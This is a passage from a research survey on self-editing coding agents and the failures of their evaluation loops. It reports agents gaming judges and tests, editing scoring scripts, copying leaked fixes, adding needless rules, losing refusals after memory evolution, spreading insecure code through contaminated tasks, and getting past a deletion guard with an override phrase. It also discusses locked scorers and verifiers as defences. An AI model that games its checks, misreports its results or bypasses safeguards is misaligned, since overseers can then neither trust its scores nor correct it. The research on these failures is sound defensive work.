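The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the report as the failure to fix and removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt.

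After that, restoring the rules would have lowered the score, because it would have brought back the supposed false alarm. Held-out cases would not have exposed the fault if their labels came from the same program. The fault was easiest to catch at the labelling step, where the program should have left a case unlabelled and sent it to a person when the string was missing. Wahi gives no figure for how much the agent's tax work suffered.

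The second fault occurred in an early prototype that tuned a judge of code quality. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge returned prose without ratings, and the program that read its replies silently entered a 3 out of 5 for every quality. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the prompt with no rubric over the working ones. A person found the problem in an audit.

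A judge can win on average error even if its scores carry no information about the programs. Suppose the reference scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A lenient judge that gives 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks the programs perfectly but is off by 1 each time. A judge that always gives 3 is off by only 0.5 on average. Counting unreadable replies would have caught the fault before the gate compared any scores. Requiring each candidate to beat a constant guess would be a useful second check.

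In a third case, the labels were correct, but the judge favoured certain keywords in the agent's explanations. The optimiser exploited this by adding a stock preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not improve. The two measures should have moved together, so a jump in one alone was a good reason to read the new prompt.

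Automatic checks did stop other bad edits. In about 50 iterations on ten task sets, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six undid edits that had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count slightly overstates how well the checks worked, because it includes the placeholder prompt that the gate had promoted. Two other rejections enforced a stricter limit than the one in the optimiser's instructions. Wahi noticed these faults while doing other work, mostly on fewer than 20 cases per task set, so the report shows that such errors can be promoted but not how often.

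### Rules for failures that never happened

An optimiser can also add a rule that the logs don't justify. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this with a small board game in *Phantom Guardrails*. (They are a different group from the one that audited harness tampering.) A model read the logs of finished games, in which every move was tagged as legal or illegal, and could switch on any of four optional hooks. One hook blocked violations of an unnamed "special rule". The program that generated the moves could not produce such a violation, so the hook was needed only when the researchers inserted a violation by hand.

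Five models made 12 attempts each in every condition:

| What the model saw | Runs that switched on the special-rule check |
|---|---|
| Legal games with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games, some with a repeated square | 15 of 60 |
| The same games, plus a note that the rules were complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same games, with instructions that did not assume failures | 0 of 60 |
| Games with a real violation | 60 of 60 |

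The models justified the needless check by citing repeated moves to the same square, even though every move was tagged "legal". Some real board games restrict repetition. Three other patterns, which resemble no familiar rule, never led to the mistake in 180 runs. GLM-5.1 made 11 of the 15 errors, and two of the five models made none.

The researchers then ran a loop for four rounds with the neutral instructions. The loop accepted any change that did not lower the score and never removed anything. The needless check was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round, and in 8, 10 and 11 runs after the next three. Wang and colleagues estimate that a run without the check has a 5% chance of adding it in each round, which would put it in 64% of runs after 20 rounds. That extrapolation is probably too high. New cases peaked in the second round, and ten of the eleven runs with the check came from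 two models, so the curve could level off once all of those models' runs have it.

The needless check stayed because the loop could not delete it. In a separate test that let models reconsider the check, they removed it 88% of the time. When the researchers accepted only proposals that cited a failure, and a program confirmed that the failure had occurred, no run kept the check and all 60 still adopted the two repairs they needed. Accepting only proposals that raised the score was less reliable, because two runs accepted the check bundled with real repairs.

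The extra check changed no outcome in the game. In a coding agent, it would take time on every run, and a badly written check could block legitimate work, but this experiment measures neither effect.

### Instruction files that keep growing

Rules also accumulate in ordinary software projects. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions, often called CLAUDE.md, which both people and agents edit. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

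Of the instructions that did disappear, 67.2% were lost in mass rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through their first mass rewrite and found that they then resumed growing, at 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before.

Outside these rewrites, an instruction became less likely to be deleted as it aged. Chakrabarti attributes this to forgetting. A rule is easy to add, but deleting it seems risky once nobody remembers which failure it was meant to prevent.

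A falling deletion rate has a different long-run effect from a constant one. Let hₖ be the chance that someone deletes an instruction k commits after it was added. The share that nobody ever deletes is

(1 − h₀)(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…

If each instruction had a constant 6% chance of being removed at each commit, fewer than 5% would remain after 50 commits. If the chance starts at 6% and halves about every three commits, roughly 74% are never removed. Chakrabarti's estimate from the repositories, excluding mass rewrites, is 74.5%. Each new commit then adds instructions that mostly stay, and the file keeps growing until someone rewrites it.

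The repository data can't show how many old instructions were no longer useful, but a controlled experiment gives better evidence. Models built a prompt for tasks with hidden requirements, which they could learn about only from vague failure reports. After 51 rounds, prompts without recorded reasons had 211.3% more instructions than the reference prompt. When the models could attach a comment to each instruction explaining why it was there, their prompts had 1.4% more. Both kinds of prompt met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions didn't help.

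Using a stronger model alone did not solve the problem. In a shorter test without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded the reference by 68% and Claude Opus 5 by 572%.

Deleting rules without knowing why they were added can also do damage. Chakrabarti compared instruction files from 11 real repositories before and after mass rewrites. Agents satisfied 42.1% of the tested requirements with the old files and 37.5% with the rewritten ones. When a model pruned the old files using reconstructed reasons for the rules, the figure was 44.2%. Without the reasons, it was 37.6%. The best time to prevent this kind of accumulation is therefore when a rule is added, because recording the reason takes only a sentence. Only 0.9% of the instructions in the repositories had a recorded reason.

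Shah and Kathrotia list unnecessary rules and growing instruction files among the recurring failures of self-improving harnesses. Their evidence for these failures comes from these same two studies, so their list is not independent evidence that the problems are common.

### Insecure code after contaminated tasks

A harmful edit is harder to remove if it helps on the tasks used for selection and doesn't affect the score on other tasks. Roesner and Kohno (2026) produced such edits in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* by giving self-modifying agents contaminated benchmark tasks. They tested the evolved agents on ten clean tasks, three times each, and counted the solutions that skipped a standard security check on web connections.

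| System and model | Insecure solutions on clean tasks | After further evolution on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 30 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 30 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | Not tested |
| Altered Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 28 of 30 |
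| Altered Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not tested |
| Altered Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not tested |

Further evolution on clean tasks didn't help because the insecure code still met those tasks' requirements, so agents gained nothing by dropping it. After evolution on a general security benchmark, 27 to 30 of 30 solutions were still insecure, even with a relevant task added. Tasks designed with knowledge of the fault reduced the count to 8 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero in the other two systems. Only HyperAgents deleted the harmful instruction completely.

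The Self-Improving Coding Agent has three model reviewers, but they did not stop it from adopting the edit. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent identified the behaviour as a bad security practice and proposed a milder rule, but the reviewers' only feedback was to simplify the guidance, and the original instruction remained. Testing the new version on clean tasks, and checking its code for security as well as function, would have exposed the fault.

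The Darwin Gödel Machine became vulnerable to the attack only after Roesner and Kohno changed its diagnosis prompt, which had told the agent to prefer general improvements. An outside attacker could not have made that change. Some models resisted the attack, and other kinds of contamination worked less well or not at all. Roesner and Kohno ran each combination once or twice, for at most 12 generations. Every task in their benchmarks was contaminated, so it is unknown whether a few bad tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect.

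While preparing the experiment, the researchers found that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, HyperAgents, had both accidentally left the reference solutions to Polyglot-style tasks in a project history that the agent could read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them in preliminary runs. The HyperAgents developers confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. The published Polyglot scores are not necessarily wrong, because the older models behind them may never have looked there. The case does show that human developers can also carry a fault from one system to the next.

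### Safety lost without an attacker

Self-improvement can weaken an agent's safety even when nobody contaminates its tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that saved strategies from its past work while its underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed the same. After three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, they gave the agent those strategies along with requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

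A second experiment used AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, to improve a workflow for short Python problems over 20 iterations. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and selected one, but it sometimes chose a detailed harmful answer over a safer one.

Arithmetic may explain much of that drop. If each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, and the workflow refuses only when all three answers do, the refusal rate is

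0.363³ = 4.8%.

That is close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because three answers to the same request are not independent. Still, the calculation shows how an edit that improves ordinary coding can remove most refusals without making any single answer less safe.

Memory can also make an agent unsafe suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety was stable until round 60 of 100 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Shao and colleagues measured safety on only ten queries at a time, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but they identified the event behind it from their logs. In 40 related cases with hand-written histories, seven models showed no unsafe behaviour without the memory, but with it, several of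 the strongest acted against the user's or the company's interests in over 60% of cases.

Agents also reused unsafe tools. In 25 scenarios, each built around a known type of vulnerability, an agent first made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe. This figure does not show how much reuse contributed, since an agent might have made the same mistake if it had written a new tool.

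All of these agents would have passed a gate that measured only coding scores or customer ratings. Testing refusals after every change to memory or workflow would have shown the decline early. Later repairs only partly reversed it. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's selection step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but a gate that doesn't measure refusals would still miss such a decline.

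### How typical these cases are

Researchers chose most of these settings because they expected something to go wrong. Wang and colleagues planted an unnecessary check, Roesner and Kohno selected a vulnerability that had looked promising in preliminary tests, and Shao and colleagues wrote many of their cases by hand. Wahi's incidents come from real use, but they include only those that somebody noticed. Chakrabarti used a broad sample but measured how long instructions last, not how much harm they do. So we can't estimate from these five studies how often an ordinary self-editing run acquires a lasting fault.

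Roesner and Kohno also evolved agents on uncontaminated tasks in eight runs, and none of the 240 solutions they tested was insecure. This is good evidence that the contaminated tasks caused the fault, but much weaker evidence that ordinary runs are safe, because solutions from the same run depend on the same edits. Even if 31% of such runs went wrong, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in eight independent runs. They also tested for only one kind of fault. The harness-tampering audit by Wang and colleagues looked for a wider range and flagged edits in the ancestry of many successful agents, although some of those findings were probably false.

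Selection was good at removing faults that lowered the score, as Wahi's six reversals show. It did not favor removing a needless check or an insecure line of code that still worked, and it worked against adding the missing tax rules.

### The missing long study

The experiments with planted or expected faults were mostly short. The agents with contaminated benchmarks evolved for 4 to 12 generations before the clean-up tests, there were four rounds in which the needless check could be added, and the coding agent built up its memory over three rounds. Some of the systems covered earlier ran for 80 rounds or more, but their developers were mainly measuring task scores. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the permission checks, leave longer histories and editors that evolve along with the agent to future work. Shah and Kathrotia consider adaptation over months of deployment an open problem.

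Research still lacks a long run in which nobody deliberately introduces a fault. Researchers would give an unmodified self-editing system a normal mix of tasks and let it accept several hundred edits. At regular intervals, they would test saved versions for security, refusals and accuracy on independently checked answers, without feeding the results back into the system. The intermediate versions matter because, as Gong and colleagues explain, testing only the final agent can't show whether harm built up gradually. The researchers would also need records of which version each edit, memory and tool came from, so they could tell inherited faults from ones with a common outside cause.

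If one run in ten develops a lasting fault, it would take 29 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80-round run cost $22,000, so 29 runs at that price would cost about $640,000, not including the additional tests. Companies that already run self-editing agents could do part of this work for much less by keeping old versions of the agents and retesting them whenever they learn of a new kind of fault.

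## What locked tests prevent and what they miss

An agent can't inflate its score by editing files if the scoring happens somewhere the agent can't access. In a locked design, the agent works in an isolated container. When it stops, a separate program applies the agent's code changes to a clean copy of the project, runs the official tests there and writes the result to a log outside the container. The gate reads only that log, so altered tests or invented results in the agent's workspace don't affect the score.

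### What to lock

*BenchShield* (2026) treats every component involved in producing the score as part of the evaluation. In a self-editing agent, those components include much more than the tests.

Making test files read-only prevents the agent from rewriting the tests, and making them unreadable also prevents it from copying the expected answers. The agent still needs feedback to propose useful changes, so builders need two sets of tests, one that the agent can read during development and a hidden one for deciding whether to accept its changes.

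The scorer needs its own process because tests have to run the agent's code. A submitted file could end the test program early with an exit code that signals success. A separate scorer that requires a result for every named test would catch this, because most of the results would be missing.

The records the scorer reads need the same protection. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent could remove its log markers because its own harness wrote the log. The container, or the service that passes requests to the model, could write that log instead. Shah and Kathrotia recommend logs that programs can add to but not change. They cite audits of commercial coding harnesses in which agents could modify or delete their own local logs.

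The selection rule and the archive of past scores also belong outside the workspace, since an agent that can edit either one has no need to change a test. Finally, the agent must not control its own permissions, or it could unlock everything else. Shah and Kathrotia's rule is that a new version never gets broader access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had:

permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent).

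The audit by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how much locking only the scoring would leave unprotected. The code that runs a version was the subject of 42% of the findings in ADAS and 41% in ScientistOne. These shares are rough because the auditing model often misnamed the operation involved.

### Locked and unlocked scoring compared

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two of these locks separately and together. The agents edited small machine-learning projects that predicted credit risk, classified images or judged the sentiment of sentences. The first lock computed the score with an outside copy of the evaluation code. The second stopped the training code from opening the held-out test data. Scripted attacks tried both kinds of cheating every time, while language-model agents were only asked to improve the metric.

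| What the researchers locked | Scripted attack falsified the score | Scripted attack trained on test data | Language-model runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results come from 120 runs per condition for each of two models, and the last column comes from 240. Locked scoring produces zeros almost by design, because the score no longer comes from the code that the agent edits. Locking has the advantage of working without anyone detecting the edit or guessing its purpose. But each lock covers only one route. With the scoring locked, the scripted attack still trained on the test data every time.

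The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often agents tamper. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, although reported scores tended to exceed the trusted ones when agents could make such edits. They used two agent set-ups in equal numbers, so a rate of exactly half could mean that one always edited the script and the other never did. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

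Newer models still take shortcuts that are easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven agents took them in 57.1% of runs on average, with individual rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. A validation rule in the prompt made little difference. The average was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it.

Locked scoring raised the language-model agents' median running time by 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to repeated evaluations and extra trusted checks. Their monitoring ran inside the same process as the training code and could miss files opened through another program, so a working system would need the operating system to enforce the lock.

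### An outside gate over many rounds

Atinafu and Cohen scored separate runs, so their results don't show whether locking helps an agent that keeps building on its own edits. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that build on their own edits in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. (This is not the group that studied rewritten skills.) Models wrote programs that played Atari games and tests for those programs, and revised both for ten rounds.

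Without an outside check, all 35 combinations of model and game finished with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests. Yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random. The researchers then added a gate that ran the old and new programs on hidden games. If b is the old program's score and c the new one's, the gate accepts the new program when

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|),

where δ and ρ set how much loss it tolerates. With δ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, for example, a program that scores 20 can be replaced by one that scores at least 18. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted its proposal.

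In a small pilot on the game Breakout, four models made the same number of proposals under each gate:

| Gate | Average final score | Average drop from the best version to the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Hidden games | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Most of the gain came with a gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the old version whenever a new one failed. Testing on hidden games added only 1.5 points. Hidden games had a much larger advantage in another comparison, averaging 21.6 against 9.6 across five models, but the two sides did not have the same number of proposals. The results favour an outside gate, but its benefit over keeping good versions is uncertain.

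Hiding the scores from agents seemed to help too. When Guo and colleagues showed agents the hidden scores, the average final score across six models fell from 21.5 to 15.4. One model accounts for about three-fifths of that difference, and its results varied widely between runs. Gains on the hidden games also didn't always carry over to the final evaluation. In one run, the gate accepted a version that raised the hidden score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final score from 17.6 to 13.8.

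### Failures that get past the lock

| Failure | Does locking stop it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites tests or edits the score | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| The agent's harness writes false records for the scorer | Only if an outside program writes the records | Outside logging |
| The agent copies answers from visible tests | Only if the tests are unreadable | Hidden tests |
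| The agent adapts to the gate's repeated decisions | No | Fresh tasks |
| The agent finds the real fix elsewhere | No | No network, clean version history, original tasks |
| An edit damages something no test measures | No | New kinds of test, such as an occasional longer time limit |

A locked scorer gives full marks to a correct patch even if the agent copied it. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave three open-weight models 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, after deleting later commits from the projects' version histories. The same three models then voted on whether each log showed an attempt to obtain an existing fix, for example by downloading a newer version of the project or reconstructing the fix from memory. People agreed with 87.8% of these verdicts in a sample of one model's runs.

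The agents looked for an existing fix in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs with the network on, and in 58.7% to 91.0% with it off. These are the success rates, with the share of runs that succeeded with the help of such a fix in brackets:

| Model | Network on | Network off | Network on, told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% (35.7%) | 71.2% (15.2%) | 73.4% (2.9%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% (63.9%) | 75.1% (18.6%) | 75.3% (2.9%) |
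| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% (72.1%) | 76.9% (26.3%) | 76.9% (5.7%) |

Cutting off the network and telling the agent to work independently lowered each model's score by similar amounts, between 7 and 13 points. The leaked answers probably added about that much. The agents used existing fixes on many more tasks than this, so they could apparently have solved most of those tasks without them.

A self-editing agent could build this shortcut into its harness by adding a tool that downloads the latest version of any project it works on, so it can copy the published fix. The tool would also raise the agent's score on held-out tasks whose fixes were online. Telling the agent to work independently is a weak safeguard because the prompt is part of the harness, and a later edit could remove the instruction. Blocking network access is more dependable, but the agent could still reproduce fixes the model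 memorized in training.

Original tasks help because they have no existing fix to find. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of such tasks, with the network off, GLM tried to find one in 57% of runs and Qwen in 74%, but neither ever succeeded. The judges marked 24% of DeepSeek's runs as successful shortcuts, so either some shortcuts still work on original tasks or the judges made mistakes.

Read-only tests don't prevent memorisation either, as the lookup-table "compiler" in SpecBench showed. Hidden tests expose this, but they become less reliable the more a search reuses them.

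A worst-case calculation shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose the gate uses n randomly chosen tasks. For a version fixed in advance, the chance that its measured pass rate exceeds its true rate by at least ε is at most e^(−2nε²). After k accept-or-reject decisions, the search could have reached any of up to 2ᵏ versions. To keep the total chance of such an error below δ, it is enough to have

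n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

With ε at five percentage points and δ at 5%, testing a single version requires about 600 tasks, and testing over 80 rounds requires about 11,700. Real searches rarely exploit the gate's decisions this efficiently, so smaller test sets can remain useful for some time. Exact scores would reveal more per round, so REUSE, a method described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, returns only the decisions.

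No amount of secrecy helps with a loss that the tests never measure. Guo and colleagues give a limit that applies to any gate:

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad edits produce the same kind of evidence. If an edit weakens an agent's refusals but leaves every coding result unchanged, TV is zero for those results. The two error rates then add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Locking the evaluator doesn't change this, but adding a test of refusals does.

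Ordinary test suites leave many such gaps. The survey cites an experiment on mini-SWE-agent in which the project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed the program's behaviour. Suites built to catch deliberately altered code rejected 59.9% of them, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left behaviour unchanged. Even these suites missed about 40% of the behaviour changes, though not every such change does harm.

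### Changing the tests safely

A permanent lock would also preserve mistakes, such as the wrong labels in Wahi's contract-review system. Tests become outdated when software dependencies change or a company tightens its rules.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes checking a new evaluator by scoring the same frozen versions with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference that neither the agent nor the loop can influence. The reference could be a set of tasks whose answers people have checked independently.

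Suppose a team has saved versions A, B and C, and is considering a stricter evaluator:

| Version | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Protected reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| B | 64 | 50 | 49 |
| C | 62 | 58 | 47 |

The new evaluator gives every version a lower score, and its scores for A and B are close to the reference. Unlike the old one, it correctly ranks A above B, but it puts C first even though C is last in the reference. Each evaluator agrees with the reference on only one of the three comparisons between versions, so the new one is stricter but no better at ranking them. The team should find out why C scores so well before adopting the new evaluator. In practice, they would need more versions and enough tasks to rule out chance, since a one-point difference like that between A and B means little.

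Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, automate a similar procedure. Their system evolves coding agents alongside models that review their code. It freezes the reviewer for a period, then replaces it only if a challenger does better on a fixed set of patches that people have already accepted or rejected. Let Q be a reviewer's true accuracy on that set. If every estimate of Q is within η of the truth, then

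Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

With η = 3 points, a replacement could therefore make the reviewer up to 6 points less accurate, but no worse.

On held-out DeepSWE tasks, the best agent from this search passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. Both percentages fit a test set of 56 tasks, which would make the difference four tasks. The result shows that a changing evaluator can work, but it is weak evidence that a changing evaluator works better than a fixed one. The system kept the benchmark's own tests in the coding score, so the reviewer never determined that score alone.

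The reference can show whether a new evaluator is more accurate, but not whether the requirements should change. If a company decides that an agent may no longer reuse a stored permission, the old reference will count some forbidden behaviour as correct. Someone with authority over the agent's purpose has to approve the new rule, and then the reference must be updated to match. The survey takes a similar position, and adds that better task scores alone don't justify relaxing a requirement. An agent can reasonably report a faulty test or draft a replacement, but it should not approve the replacement, because the new test may favour its own versions.

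### Scores that outlive their rules

Old scores can keep an unsafe program running after a rule changes, as Zhang and colleagues found with programs that check permissions. They also compared two places where a system could apply the new tests. It could test the programs from which new versions start, the program that actually runs, or both. These are the numbers of unsafe programs still running at the end of 72 search histories:

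| Programs tested under the new rules | Unsafe on the original test suite | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 23 |
| Parents only | 22 | 23 |
| Running program only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the parents gave later edits a safer starting point but left the same number of unsafe programs running. Builders should therefore recheck the running program first. If every saved program fails under the new rules, the safe response is to pause until one passes, as Zhang and colleagues did in a separate test.

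Updating the scores also helped the agents do permitted work, raising the number of fully correct programs from 7 to 48 in a matched set of 48 histories.

Rescoring a large archive can take a lot of computation. Iacob and colleagues reduce it by recording which evaluator contributed to each score. When an evaluator changes, the system erases only the scores that depended on it and rescores old versions when the search returns to them. It can often reuse their saved outputs, such as when a new reviewer judges the same patch, but it must run the code again when a test calls it in a new way.

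Spacing out evaluator changes also limits the cost. If each change comes after ρ times as many evaluations as the one before, a run with B evaluations needs at most

ρB / (ρ − 1)

rescored results for each evaluator that can change. With ρ = 2 and 1,000 evaluations, that is at most 2,000. An urgent safety rule can't wait for the next scheduled change, however, so any version that might run needs an immediate check.

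### What each view should concede

Locking the scorer is not enough on its own. The agent also needs an environment without leaked answers, and as long as it keeps editing itself, someone has to keep supplying hidden tasks and reviewing what the tests leave out.

Many failures have a complete remedy, even though automatic judges have limits. An agent rewriting its score is a problem of access, which builders can solve without a perfect judge. The theorems about the limits of automatic judges still apply to locked tests, but they are no reason to leave the scoring script in the agent's workspace.

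Under the third view, claims about a model's ceiling require clean scores. In Ludwig and colleagues' experiment, access to existing fixes changed the scores by 7 to 13 points, even though the weights stayed the same. Researchers could mistake a gain of that size for a better harness, or the effect of losing access for the model reaching its limit.

To test whether locking is enough, researchers could run the same self-editing system under four conditions, with the same model and computing budget each time. In the first, the agent can edit the scorer and its records, inside a sandbox that protects everything else. The second locks the scorer, records, selection rule and permissions but leaves the tests readable. The third also hides the gate's tests from the agent and returns only the gate's decisions. The fourth also adds new tasks regularly and removes access to existing fixes.

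Researchers would score saved versions on a protected reference that none of the loops had used, and calculate

false gain = gain in measured score − gain on the reference.

If false gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of five points, detecting a five-point difference between two conditions with 80% power takes about 16 runs of each. Four conditions would therefore take 64 runs, which would cost about $1.4 million if each cost $22,000, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run did. A cheaper model or a shorter search would reduce this.

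Locking would be enough for that system if false gain stayed near zero throughout the run in the second condition and separate tests found no decline in security or refusals. If false gain disappeared only in the third or fourth condition, builders would also need hidden or fresh tasks. If agents still became less safe in the fourth condition, builders would have to examine the edits as well as the scores.

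## Checking the edits themselves by audit, verified rules and human review

An edit can make an agent less safe without changing any locked score, for example by weakening its refusals. But the edit must still change the agent's code, prompts or memory, so builders can look for the problem there without waiting for a test to reveal it.

### Edits that come with a prediction

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent that edits the harness has to predict what each change will do. Prompts, tools, memory and other components are in separate files, and each change is saved as its own commit so the system can undo it separately. For each change, the agent records in a manifest the failure it saw, the likely cause, and which tasks the change should fix or might break. After the next round, a program compares these predictions with the results, and the system undoes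 changes that didn't work. The agent may not edit the evaluator, the logs or the base model's settings.

Lin and colleagues started from a harness with only a command shell, and ten rounds with GPT-5.4 raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness. The gain is 13 more successes in 178 runs, and some of it is probably luck, because they chose the best version by its score on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search did not use, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though the new harness used 12% fewer tokens.

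The agent predicted its fixes much better than the damage it caused. Of the fixes it predicted, 33.7% happened, and it predicted 51.4% of all the fixes that happened. Both rates are roughly five times what random guessing would achieve. But it predicted only five of the 45 cases in which a task got worse. Its list of at-risk tasks is a poor guide to what needs retesting, so the system has to rerun every task.

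Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the edit worked. A task that passes half the time will by chance fail both runs before an edit and pass both runs after it about once in 16 times. Edits also affect each other's results. Tested alone, the new memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) added 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, a total of 11.1, but the complete harness gained only 7.3.

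This method caught a flaw in one of the system's own edits. An agent had rendered a correct image and then deleted it while tidying up, so the editing agent added a guard that blocked such deletions once a final check had passed, unless the agent used an override phrase. Two rounds later, an agent that had set up a working web server used the phrase and deleted the page it was meant to serve. The next edit removed the override for files of this kind, and the task passed in both runs. The system found this loophole because it lowered the score. Comparing predictions with results would not have revealed the loophole if it had exposed a password without affecting any task.

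A program can't easily check the reasoning behind an edit the way it can check a prediction against results. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests having agents record their reasoning and the inputs they relied on. An automatic check then confirms that the record exists and the inputs are accurate. If an input changes later, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. In a self-editing harness, this could flag an old rule for review when the tool it was written for changes.

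### Rules that a program can prove

Some properties of an edit can be proved before it runs. Linux already does this with eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the core of the operating system. As *Keel* (2026) explains, a verifier first checks that each program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and finishes on every input.

*Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents. Products such as Claude Code and Codex have fixed settings for when to compact a conversation (replace it with a shorter version). In the paper's harness, ext, the agent writes its own policies for how it runs, and a verifier proves that each policy satisfies the specified rules before loading it. This requires far less than the Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite will help.

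The logic of such a proof is simple. Let C be the condition that the rule requires, and P what must be true for the program to reach a given step. The step is safe if

P ∧ ¬C

can never be true, meaning that the program can't reach the step while breaking the rule. Suppose a rule says that compaction must keep at least ten messages, and the agent's policy deletes messages only when at least 15 will remain. Breaking the rule would require a number that is both at least 15 and below 10. No such number exists, so the policy obeys the rule for conversations of any length.

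This doesn't prove that the policy is good. It could keep the last 15 messages and delete the first, which told the agent never to touch the production database. A proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote, and whether the agent works better has to be tested separately. In their demonstration, Wang and Akella had Claude Opus 5.5 build a social-media server similar to Mastodon with a context budget of 100,000 tokens, using either Claude Code's ordinary compaction or ext's. They say the timing of compaction decides whether the build finishes, but they ran each setup only once, so the demonstration can't separate the policy's effect from chance.

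A verifier can also reject a safe program or accept an unsafe one. The Linux verifier rejects some safe programs because it works with approximations. Such rejections are a consequence of making a verifier sound, and they are usually tolerable. Accepting an unsafe program is worse, and *Keel* reports that some of the rewrite rules used in proofs about these programs were unsound. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) calls the verifier a single point of failure that is fundamentally difficult to test.

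Proving more conditions does not catch defects that no rule covers. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), a supervised coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, and a prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about it. Supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects. Proof is therefore best suited to narrow, important rules that are easy to state, such as a ban on writing to the scorer's files.

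### Improving without benchmark scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, remove task scores from the loop. Their method, ELITE, starts each round by having the model read the source code of the current agent, called the parent, and propose seven improvements. ELITE implements each improvement separately from that same parent. Fixed checks then reject versions that don't compile, lack a required interface or change files outside the permitted area. The model reads the surviving versions, decides which changes work well together, and writes a new version that combines them. If this version passes a stricter set of checks, including a short trial of the main program, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

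These are average scores over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the time and cost of the search:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
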